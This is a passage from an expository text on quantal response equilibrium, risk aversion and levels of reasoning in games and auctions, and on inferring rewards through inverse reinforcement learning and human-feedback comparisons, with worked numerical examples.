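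Small errors can also reinforce one another. In Goeree and Holt's version of the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the person who claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. Each player does best by claiming one cent less than the other whenever possible, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 180 cents, close to 80% of people claimed 180. With a penalty of 5 cents, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average claim was 280. If the other person claims 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 gains 179 cents when the penalty is 180, but only 4 cents when it is 5. Noisy players often pass up a gain of 4 cents, and when some players make high claims, others lose less by doing the same.

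### Noise or risk aversion

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey attribute the weak response to the 90-cent prize to risk aversion. They tested this explanation with a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one. Payoffs are in cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up is safe for Row and Left is safe for Column. If players care only about average payoffs, Column can't choose Left more than half the time in any QRE in which people favour the better action. Suppose Column chose Right with probability R below 50%. Row's average payoff from Up minus that from Down is 320R − 170, which would be negative, so Row would play Up with probability U below 50%. Column's average payoff from Right minus that from Left is 170 − 320U, which would then be positive, so Column would choose Right more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

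Sixty-eight students played this game for ten rounds with changing partners. They chose Right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in all six sessions. Adding a coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, to the logit model made it fit the data. The estimate of r was 0.44 in this game, 0.43 in the experiment with the 90-cent prize and 0.42 in Ochs's data. The same students' choices between simple lotteries with the same prizes gave an estimate of 0.31.

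At r = 0.43, a prize of 90 cents is worth 9^0.57 ≈ 3.5 times as much as a prize of 10 cents. That is close to the ratios of 3.4 and 4.0 that the observer inferred above. Risk aversion can also explain why multiplying Row's payoffs by four in one of these games barely changed what people did. Higher stakes should make Row's choices more precise, but in the fitted model the curvature of utility almost exactly offsets this.

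The estimates agree impressively well, but r may not measure risk aversion in the usual sense. Ochs, like Dean and Neligh, paid people in chances of winning a prize, which should have made their attitudes to risk irrelevant. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this precaution failed. Another possibility is that people respond less than proportionally to large numbers of any kind. If so, an adviser who used r = 0.42 to choose someone's investments would be mistaking how she reads payoff tables for how much she dislikes losing money.

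### Why people bid too much

The same question arises in auctions. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, so a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. In experiments, people usually bid more than the Nash equilibrium for bidders who care only about average profit.

Risk aversion is one explanation, since a higher bid acts as insurance against losing. Take two bidders whose values for the object are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the other person bids a fixed fraction of her value, the chance of winning is proportional to one's own bid b. A bidder with value v then maximises b(v − b)^(1−r), which gives

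b = v/(2 − r)

With r = 0, she bids half her value. With r = 0.52, she bids 68% of it.

Noise is another explanation for overbidding, because people should make more of the errors that cost them little. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (2002), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reported an experiment with two treatments that differed in how much overbidding cost relative to underbidding. People overbid in both, but more often where overbidding was cheaper, as QRE predicts. Fitting the bids required both noise and risk aversion, with the risk-aversion parameter r estimated at 0.52.

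It is hard to tell from bids alone whether r reflects attitudes to money, because the bid that maximises P(v − b)^(1−r), where P is the chance of winning, also maximises P^(1/(1−r))(v − b). A bidder with r = 0.52 therefore behaves like someone who values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 50% chance of winning as if it were 24%. Goeree and colleagues found that a model of distorted probabilities was essentially equivalent to risk aversion in their data, while a model in which people enjoy winning fitted significantly worse. A later experiment, *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, explains the bids by combining risk aversion with misperceived probabilities, and gives risk aversion a smaller role than earlier work did.

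These explanations matter to economists who use bids to estimate what an object is worth to people. For bidders who care only about average profit, the Nash equilibrium condition with N bidders is

v = b + G(b)/[(N − 1)g(b)]

where G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is their density. An analyst can estimate both from past auctions and convert each bid into a value. In the example, someone with r = 0.52 who values the object at 10 bids 6.76. The formula turns this into 13.5, an overestimate of 35%.

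Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, checked structural estimates of bidders' values against experimental auctions in which the researchers had assigned those values. They compared Nash equilibrium with and without risk aversion, a learning model and QRE. Nash equilibrium without risk aversion, adjusted to let bidders differ from one another, recovered values quite close to the true ones. Evidently a less realistic model of behaviour can still give good estimates of values, though the adjustment may have accounted for some of the bidders' departures from theory. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest, for example, that some bidders may have felt a slight thrill from winning.

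### Levels of reasoning

Another family of models drops the assumption of correct beliefs. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead replies to a mixture of all the levels below her own.

In the small game, a level-1 Row expects Column to play Left or Right with equal probability, and so plays Up. A level-1 Column expects the same randomness from Row, which makes her indifferent, so suppose that she also picks at random. At level 2, Row still plays Up, and Column expects Up and plays Right. If 20% of people are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 40% at level 2, Row plays Up 90% of the time and Column plays Left 30% of the time. QRE at a precision of 1 gives 89% and 31%.

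The two models fit these frequencies about equally well but lead to different conclusions about payoffs. Under this level-k model, Row would play the same way for any prize above 1, so the observer can infer only that it is above 1. Changing the prize would help distinguish the models. If it fell from 9 to 4, level-k with the same mix of people would predict no change, while QRE would predict that Up falls from 89% to 72%. In the experiments with repeated play, Up did become less common, which favours a model where choices respond to the size of payoffs.

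Letting players of each level respond noisily combines the two ideas. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and a noisy version of level-k on ten data sets. They fitted each model to some of the data and tested it on the rest, and the noisy level-k model predicted best. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* studied auctions for an object whose common value is the highest of the bidders' private signals. QRE roughly matched the bids, and combining it with any of several models of mistaken beliefs similarly improved the fit.

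Levels of reasoning can also explain why people play the same game differently when an experimenter changes only how they state their choices. In a centipede game, two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. An experimenter can let them play move by move, or ask each to say in advance when she would take. Standard theory treats the two methods as equivalent, but a level-0 player, who chooses at random, behaves differently under each. If she has up to three turns, she takes at her first chance half the time when she chooses at random at each turn, but only a quarter of the time when she chooses at random among the plans "first", "second", "third" and "never". More sophisticated players who expect her to wait longer when she plans in advance will also wait longer.

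In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the same people play six centipede games and collected their choices in three ways. People did stop later when they chose a plan of this kind. A cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses fitted the data better than either the hierarchy or QRE alone. An observer who treated the two procedures as equivalent might mistake the later stopping for greater generosity or trust.

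How deeply people reason also depends on the game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these data predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. Results from a simplified version of the network suggest that people's ability to find good replies and to reason about the other player varied with the game's complexity. A precision parameter or a distribution of reasoning levels estimated in one game may therefore be wrong for another.

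### Whether QRE can fit anything

The logit rule is a special case of QRE. In the general form, each player follows a random utility model in which payoff shocks average zero. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further restrictions on the shocks, QRE can reproduce any choice frequencies in any game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen.

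An example with two actions illustrates their argument. Suppose Row's expected payoff from Up is 1 lower than from Down, given how Column plays, but Row plays Up 90% of the time. Let the shock to Up's payoff be +1.1 with probability 0.9 and −9.9 with probability 0.1, and let Down have no shock. The average shock is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, and Up has the higher payoff after the shock exactly 90% of the time. The same construction works for Column, taking Row's frequencies as given. Both players are then responding to correct beliefs, so the observed frequencies form a QRE.

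Requiring both shocks to have the same distribution does not help if they can be correlated. Suppose the shock to Down is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5.5 and 5.5, and the shock to Up is always 1.1 higher, except that it wraps round to the bottom of the range when it would exceed 5.5. Both shocks then have the same uniform distribution. Up's shock wraps round a tenth of the time. Otherwise it is 1.1 higher than Down's, which is enough for the player to choose Up.

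A good fit in one game is therefore weak evidence for QRE in general. It may still be evidence for logit QRE, which is much more restrictive. In the small game, logit equilibria with a common precision form a single curve through the square of possible frequencies, and the pair 64% and 23% is not on it. The result is a more serious problem for inferring preferences, because if any payoffs are compatible with any frequencies, the frequencies from one game contain no information about payoffs. The same applies to a single person choosing from a menu.

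Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with regular QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action must become more likely when its expected payoff rises and the others stay fixed (responsiveness), and a better action must always be more likely than a worse one (monotonicity). The shocks in both constructions above violate monotonicity because they make Row usually choose the worse action.

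Monotonicity alone restores some information about payoffs. If Row plays Up 89% of the time, Up must be the better action on average. Given that Column plays Left 31% of the time, Row's prize must be at least 2.2. By similar reasoning, Column's win at Down-Left is worth at most 8.4 times her win at Up-Right. These bounds replace the Nash observer's estimates, and the true values of 9 and 1 lie within them. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* also requires forms of symmetry across players and actions, which narrows the predictions without assuming the logit rule.

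But monotonicity can fail for good reasons. Nested logit, the usual remedy for the red-bus/blue-bus problem, violates it by design. Haile and colleagues prefer to compare games with different payoffs and assume that the distribution of the shocks stays the same. Under that assumption, Up must become more common if its advantage over Down increases, given how Column actually plays in each game. This assumption is also doubtful. In studies that Haile and colleagues review, researchers often had to estimate a new precision for each set of payoffs, and a single value predicted poorly across games.

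### Mistaken beliefs and M equilibrium

In noisy belief equilibrium, players always give the best reply to what they believe, but their beliefs vary randomly around the truth, whereas QRE puts all the noise into actions. In the small game, Row plays Up whenever she believes that the chance of Left is above 10%. If the true chance is 20%, most of her beliefs will be above 10%, so she usually plays Up. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change behaviour in this model, but it greatly reduces errors in a logit QRE with a fixed precision.

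To separate the two kinds of noise, Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for their beliefs as well as their choices. Participants played matching-pennies games with six different values of Row's prize, several times each and with no feedback. People chose an action more often when their stated beliefs made it more attractive, as responsiveness requires. But Row players violated monotonicity. Over some ranges of beliefs, they usually chose the action with the lower expected payoff, typically when the better action was also more likely to pay nothing. Diminishing sensitivity to payoffs could explain this. It would not be ordinary risk aversion, since the payoffs were again chances of winning a prize.

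Players' beliefs were also biased. Row players' beliefs were slightly too close to 50%, while Column players greatly overestimated how often Row would choose Up when Row's prize was large. Friedman and Ward suggest that facing the unequal payoffs makes Row players think harder about their opponents. They also calculated what people would have done with correct beliefs, and with their actual beliefs but no errors in choosing. Neither calculation matched the data. Noise in actions mattered more for Row and noise in beliefs mattered more for Column, so someone who fits a model with only one kind of noise will attribute the effects of the other to payoffs.

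M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced, does not specify a form for either kind of noise. It requires only that players choose actions more often the better those actions seem to them, and that their beliefs, even if wrong, rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. It predicts a region instead of a point. In the small game, Row must play Up at least half the time and Column must play Left between 10% and 50% of the time. This region covers a fifth of all possible combinations. It contains the observed 64% and 23% and every logit equilibrium in the table, and the Nash equilibrium is at one corner. M equilibrium gives the same bounds on payoffs as monotonicity with correct beliefs, 2.2 and 8.4 in the example, so an observer who is unsure about people's beliefs can use it here without widening the bounds. However, Friedman and Ward's evidence against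 monotonicity also counts against M equilibrium.

All the noise models so far assume that players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, instead let players' choices be correlated and allow each action to fall short of the best one by some margin. Their model fits data from twelve games between humans much better than logit QRE does. Some of this advantage may come from its flexibility, since in a game with two actions per player it has four adjustable margins and only three frequencies are free to vary. Logit QRE fitted better in human-AI games that the researchers constructed so that choices were independent.

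### Estimating payoffs from play

Inverse game theory infers payoffs from observed play. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops an estimator for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the players are in a logit QRE with a known precision, that rounds are independent, and that the payoffs are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights. Given the players' action frequencies, the log odds between any two of a player's actions are a linear function of the weights. If one player has m actions and the other has n, this gives m + n − 2 linear equations.

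The method has two steps. The analyst estimates the frequencies from the data, then finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations, using least squares. Suppose that Row wins a from Column at Up-Left and b at Down-Right, and nothing otherwise. With a precision of 1, the equations are

ln(U/(1 − U)) = aL − b(1 − L)

ln(L/(1 − L)) = −aU + b(1 − U)

If Row plays Up 51% of the time and Column plays Left 26% of the time, the left-hand sides are 0.04 and −1.05, and the solution is a = 3.0 and b = 1.0.

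Liao and colleagues proved that the weights have a unique solution exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. In the example, this condition fails if a equals b. Both players then choose each action half the time, and both equations reduce to a = b. The observer learns that the two prizes are equal but not how large they are. In such cases, the method returns the whole set of payoffs that fit.

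Sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, because errors in the observed frequencies shrink at that rate and the solution changes smoothly with the frequencies. In the example, the standard error of a is about 0.33 after 1,000 rounds and 0.033 after 100,000. But as with any logit model, assuming half the true precision doubles every estimated payoff, however many rounds the analyst observes. The method's counterpart for games that unfold over time belongs with inverse reinforcement learning.

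Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, object that inferring payoffs from QRE is intractable in general, because computing a QRE is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. The two-step method avoids this problem by using the observed frequencies instead of solving for the equilibrium. They also question how players could come to know one another's probabilities. In one alternative they propose, each player makes a logit response to the other's action in the previous round.

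This model can lead to very different conclusions about payoffs. In the small game with a prize of 9 and a precision of 1, it predicts Up 60% of the time and Left 45%, compared with 89% and 31% in the QRE. Row plays Up only 27% of the time after seeing Right, whereas in the QRE she always responds to the average chance of Left. Only this model predicts that Row's choice depends on Column's last move, so a record of the order of play, which overall frequencies leave out, could show which model is closer.

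## Quantal response in inverse reinforcement learning

When choices come in sequence, the value of each depends on the ones that follow, so an observer has to infer rewards from the whole sequence. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. IRL starts with the behaviour of someone who already knows what to do and tries to infer the reward. It is useful for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to define, such as scrambling an egg.

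### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even unlimited data from such a demonstrator do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else also fits.

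Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. But real demonstrations are noisy, and often no sensible reward function makes them clearly better than the alternatives. The logit rule gives every reward function a likelihood, so the observer can compare them by how well they predict the data.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

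Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir took this step in 2007. In their model, the person applies the logit rule to the optimal Q-values Q\*, which assume that she will act perfectly from the next step onwards:

P(a | s) = exp(λQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λQ\*(s, b))

Take the driver's earlier decision problem, in which the motorway is worth 4, the lake road costs 1 and reaches the lake with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the observer knows everything except the reward for stopping at the lake, and thinks 5, 8 and 11 equally likely. With a precision of 1, seven lake mornings out of ten give:

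| Reward for stopping | Q\* of the lake road | P(lake road) | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.60 | 20% | 0.000006 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 4.76 | 68% | 0.002205 | 0.957 |
| 11 | 6.92 | 95% | 0.000093 | 0.040 |

In a larger problem there are too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm samples them with a random walk:

1. Guess a reward function and solve the Bellman equation for Q\*.
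2. Multiply the logit probabilities of all the observed actions together, then multiply the result by the prior probability of the guess.
3. Change the guess slightly at random and repeat the first two steps.
4. If the new product is higher, move to the new guess. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one.
5. Repeat many thousands of times. The share of time the walk spends at each reward function approximates its posterior probability.

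Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method picks the most probable reward under one particular prior. Rawat and Rust note that this prior favours rewards that are zero in most places, an assumption implicit in the margin method.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a different approach from 2008. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of driving, turns and stops at the lake. A policy that collects the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies do this, and Ziebart's method picks the one with the highest entropy. As with a single choice, maximising entropy leads to a logit rule. The Q-values in the rule now satisfy

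Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/λ) ln Σₐ exp(λQ(s, a))

and the probability of taking action a in state s is exp(λ[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). The expression for V(s) is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function that is always slightly higher and approaches the maximum as the precision rises. Someone who follows this policy is maximising her reward plus 1/λ times the entropy of her choices.

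The algorithm finds the weights as follows:

1. Guess the weights.
2. In a backward pass, solve the soft Bellman equation and calculate the choice probabilities.
3. In a forward pass, start from the person's initial state and use these probabilities to calculate how much of each feature she should collect on average.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that she actually collects more of than predicted, and lower the weight of any that she collects less of.
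5. Repeat until the predicted and observed amounts match.

If the driver stops at the lake on 54% of mornings, a guess of 6 for the reward of stopping is too low, because it predicts 27%. A guess of 10 is too high, because it predicts 72%, and the algorithm settles at 8. The gap between observed and predicted amounts is proportional to the slope of the log-likelihood, so the weights that match the features are also the maximum likelihood estimates. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

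Their original version was flawed when outcomes were uncertain, because it made the probability of a path proportional to the chance of its random events times exp(total reward). Suppose a safe road is worth 0 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. With a precision of 1, the safe road gets a weight of 1 and the risky one gets ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76, so the formula predicts that people take the risky road 79% of the time, although both roads are worth 0 on average. Ziebart later corrected this by counting only the entropy of the person's own choices, which gives the soft Bellman equation above and a prediction of 50%.

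### Unobserved tastes

Economists had reached the same equation about twenty years earlier. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the person makes no mistakes. She takes the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that only she can see, as in a random utility model. If the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution with mean zero, the expected value of that maximum is V(s) in the soft Bellman equation. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines.

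In this model, the entropy bonus is the average payoff shock, unseen by the observer, of the actions a person takes. She takes an unattractive action only when its shock is large, and an action's average shock when she takes it is −(1/λ) ln P(a | s). Averaging this over all her actions gives 1/λ times the entropy. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for people to value randomness itself, but a person can value having options because she will know which one suits her best when she chooses.

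The economists' estimation methods are also close to Ziebart's algorithm. Rust's method solves the soft Bellman equation for each candidate set of parameters and keeps the set with the highest likelihood. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller developed a faster method that starts from the observed choice frequencies and avoids solving the equation repeatedly, much like the shortcut for estimating precision in games. Both methods normally assume that the shocks are independent over time, which would be false for a driver who is running late all week because of a sick child.

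### A fork with two equal branches

Researchers often confuse two models of sequential choice, partly because both use a logit rule. Bayesian IRL assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and applies the rule to optimal Q-values. Maximum-entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice assume that she is a soft planner, who also values the entropy of her later choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses them as separate models of behaviour.

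The two models can lead to different rewards from the same choices. Suppose a walker can go straight home, which ends the task, or take a path that forks into two equally good branches. Going home has a reward of 0, as does each branch. The observer wants to know the reward θ of the path to the fork. The precision is 1 and there is no discounting. Two-thirds of walkers take the path.

A Boltzmann-rational walker assigns the fork the value of its best branch, which is 0. The path then has a Q-value of θ, and she takes it with probability exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)). This probability is two-thirds when θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, so an observer who uses this model and sees two-thirds of walkers take the path infers that they like it better than going home.

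A soft planner values the fork at ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69. The Q-value of the path is therefore θ + 0.69, and the probability of taking it is 2exp(θ)/(1 + 2exp(θ)). This probability is two-thirds when θ = 0, so an observer with this model who sees the path taken two-thirds of the time infers that the rewards are equal.

Closing one branch of the path could show whether walkers are Boltzmann-rational or soft planners, whereas observing more walkers cannot. Boltzmann-rational walkers would still take the path two-thirds of the time, but soft planners would take it half the time because they would no longer benefit from having a choice of branches.

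Another possibility is that the walker expects to make mistakes and does not enjoy them. This model applies the idea of quantal response equilibrium to her own future behaviour. Suppose one branch is worth 0 and the other −2. A Boltzmann-rational walker values the fork at 0, and a soft planner values it at 0.13. A walker who knows she will take the bad branch by mistake 12% of the time values it at −0.24, so she has a reason to avoid the fork.

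### Routes that are nearly the same

When the environment is deterministic, soft planning without discounting is the same as a single logit choice among whole paths, or trajectories. The walker's three trajectories have equal total rewards, so the walker takes each a third of the time. This is the same problem as the red and blue buses. If the two branches were the left and right sides of one wide path, we would not expect the division to attract more walkers.

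Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested logit choice among trajectories with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Each person chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first and equally short. Logit choice predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but it was 41%.

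To correct the prediction, Bobu and colleagues divide the weight of each trajectory by the number of others like it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(λR(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar its features are to those of ξ′. If the three routes on the right count as identical, together they get the weight of one route, and the model predicts that 47.5% of people will still go left. The observed 41% differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. However, only 37 people saw the extra routes, so a smaller correction would also fit.

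The correction affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. Suppose one route goes left and three nearly identical ones go right, the precision is 1, and the observer is deciding whether people like both sides equally or prefer the demonstrated side by 2. Under ordinary logit, a demonstration on the left multiplies the odds of a preference over indifference by 2.8. A demonstration on the right multiplies them by only 1.3, because two other routes would have been just as good. With the correction, the factor is 1.8 in both cases. An observer using ordinary logit therefore learns too much from routes with few close alternatives and too little from routes with many.

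Whether this correction makes the inferred rewards more accurate depends on how people choose. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues inferred rewards best when they used the same model that had generated the demonstrations. They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In a task where the mug had to stay away from a laptop, the correction made inferences from a single demonstration depend less on which alternatives were sampled when the sample was small. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, ordinary logit gave more consistent results. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which model was more accurate.

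### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the study of Google Maps trips mentioned earlier, is the largest published application of IRL. Its road network has about 200 million states. The largest model has 360 million parameters because it includes a separate reward for every stretch of road and a neural network that uses features such as travel time and road surface.

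The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. Choosing the fastest route predicted 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and IRL raised it to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9% over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested in nine cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of 24.1%.

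The study also compared the two logit models. Its algorithm models travellers as soft planners for the next H steps who take the best route after that. With H = 1 this is the Boltzmann-rational model, and with no limit on H it is maximum-entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may consider many routes for the near future and simplify the rest.

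The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the most accurate version beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. With the largest reward model, maximum-entropy IRL did slightly better than the Boltzmann-rational model for cars and slightly worse for two-wheelers. All the methods predicted far better than the hand-tuned penalties, so the choice of reward model mattered much more here than the choice between logit models.

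A model can predict behaviour accurately even if the rewards it learns do not reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked one road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the error. People drove that way because the road was open, not necessarily because they preferred a gated road.

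### What a perfect fit leaves open

Suppose that the soft planning model is exactly right, the observer knows the precision, the discount factor and how the environment works, and she has unlimited data. She can then calculate differences between Q-values from the log odds:

ln[P(a | s)/P(b | s)] = λ[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

But a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows, and choices do not show how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can pick any number v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits perfectly:

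r(s, a) = (1/λ) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Using v as the value function confirms this. Adding the discounted value of the next state to r(s, a) gives Q(s, a) = (1/λ) ln P(a | s) + v(s). The sum of exp(λQ(s, a)) over all actions is then exp(λv(s)), so v solves the soft Bellman equation and the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to infer from only n(k − 1) free probabilities, which leaves one unknown for each state.

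Two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by what Ng et al. (1999) called potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which policy is best. For example, paying someone when she arrives at the lake and taking the same amount back when she leaves would not affect her choices.

If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives the trivial reward (1/λ) ln P(a | s), under which people like doing whatever they usually do. This reward reproduces past behaviour perfectly, but its predictions can be badly wrong when the environment changes. As a soft planner, the driver takes the lake road on 68% of mornings. Suppose the gate on the lake road closes for good, so that the road now leads straight to the office. Her true rewards are still −1 for the lake road and 4 for the motorway, so she will take the lake road on 0.7% of mornings. The trivial reward predicts that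 she will still take it on 68% of mornings.

If the council instead bans stopping at the lake but leaves the roads alone, both rewards give the correct prediction that she will take the lake road on 2.8% of mornings. The ban removes an action but does not change where the other actions lead, so the shaping terms still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite more general results on which predictions remain correct.

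This ambiguity matters especially to economists, who often want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate by much. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then used those estimates to predict the effects of a lower one.

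### Anchor actions and changed environments

One remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known. If a₀ is this anchor action, then

V(s) = Q(s, a₀) − (1/λ) ln P(a₀ | s)

and the observer can solve for V and then for all the other rewards. Suppose she knows that driving past the lake without stopping is worth 2 and that the driver does this on only 0.25% of her visits. The value of being at the lake is then 2 − ln 0.0025 = 8.0. If the observer also knows that the motorway is worth 4, the same method gives a value of 5.14 for being at home. The reward of the lake road is then 5.14 + ln 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 8.0, or −1, which is correct.

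A wrong anchor produces wrong rewards without making the fit worse. If the observer assumes that driving past the lake is worth 0, she will infer 6 for stopping instead of 8, and 0.44 for the slow climb instead of −1. She will then predict that the driver would take the lake road on 2.8% of mornings when the gate is closed, four times the true figure. Some settings have a more natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues, who assumed that a reader who abandons a story gets nothing more from it.

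Another remedy is to watch the same person in a changed environment. While the gate is closed, both roads lead to the office, so the driver's log odds of −5 for the lake road measure the difference in immediate reward between the roads. When the gate is open 80% of the time, her log odds are 0.76. The increase of 5.76 equals 0.9 × 0.8 times the value of being at the lake, so that value is 8. Her choices at the lake then give the rewards of stopping and driving past. The observer still cannot tell whether both roads are pleasant or both unpleasant, but this does not affect any choice in the example.

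Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine all the rewards, up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in the discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for this, including for two people in the same environment who discount the future differently. But the two people must have the same rewards, which is hard to check.

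Small changes to the environment are of little use in practice. If the gate were open 79% of the time instead of 80%, the log odds would change by only 0.009 times the value of the lake, so an error of 0.05 in measuring that change would shift the estimated value by 5.6. An observer who can choose the environments does better. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents an algorithm for choosing them, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

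Restricting the form of the reward can also help. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) developed adversarial IRL, which trains a neural network to tell real behaviour from simulated behaviour and uses its output to improve the reward. They split the learned reward into a true reward and a shaping term. If nothing in the environment is random and the true reward depends only on the state, the method recovers the true reward up to a constant. In one test, they learned a reward from the behaviour of a simulated four-legged creature and then disabled two of its legs. The creature learned to crawl using the learned reward, whereas a policy that only imitated the original behaviour failed completely. But many human rewards also depend on actions. For example, a driver may care how she reaches the office as well as whether she gets there.

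### Pairwise comparisons

Many AI developers now ask people to compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge examples of a system's behaviour, a reward model learns from these judgements, and the system then learns to earn that reward. Companies use this method to train large language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing is usually easier than demonstrating and does not require the person to be good at the task. People also do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

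The usual model of a comparison is a one-step logit choice between two trajectories, with the total reward of each as its utility. Jeon and colleagues also treat many other kinds of feedback as logit choices from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Someone who switches a robot off chooses a trajectory in which it stops over the one it would otherwise have followed. The observer can multiply the logit probabilities from all these sources to update her beliefs about the reward. But outside an explicit comparison, she has to guess which options the person considered, and a wrong guess can distort her estimate of the reward.

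A comparison may reveal less than a demonstration because it involves only two options. If both trajectories reach the goal, the person's choice doesn't show how much they value reaching it. However, comparisons can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Shaping changes a trajectory's total reward by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, so comparing trajectories with different endings can reveal this change.

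This works only if people judge what happens in the clip and ignore what is likely to happen next. Suppose the driver compares a clip of the motorway with a clip of the climb to the lake. If she judges only what she sees, the rewards are 4 and −1, and with a precision of 1 she prefers the motorway 99.3% of the time. If she also thinks about the view to come, she prefers the motorway only 32% of the time. An observer who fits the standard model to those answers will conclude that she likes the climb itself.

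### Several people at once

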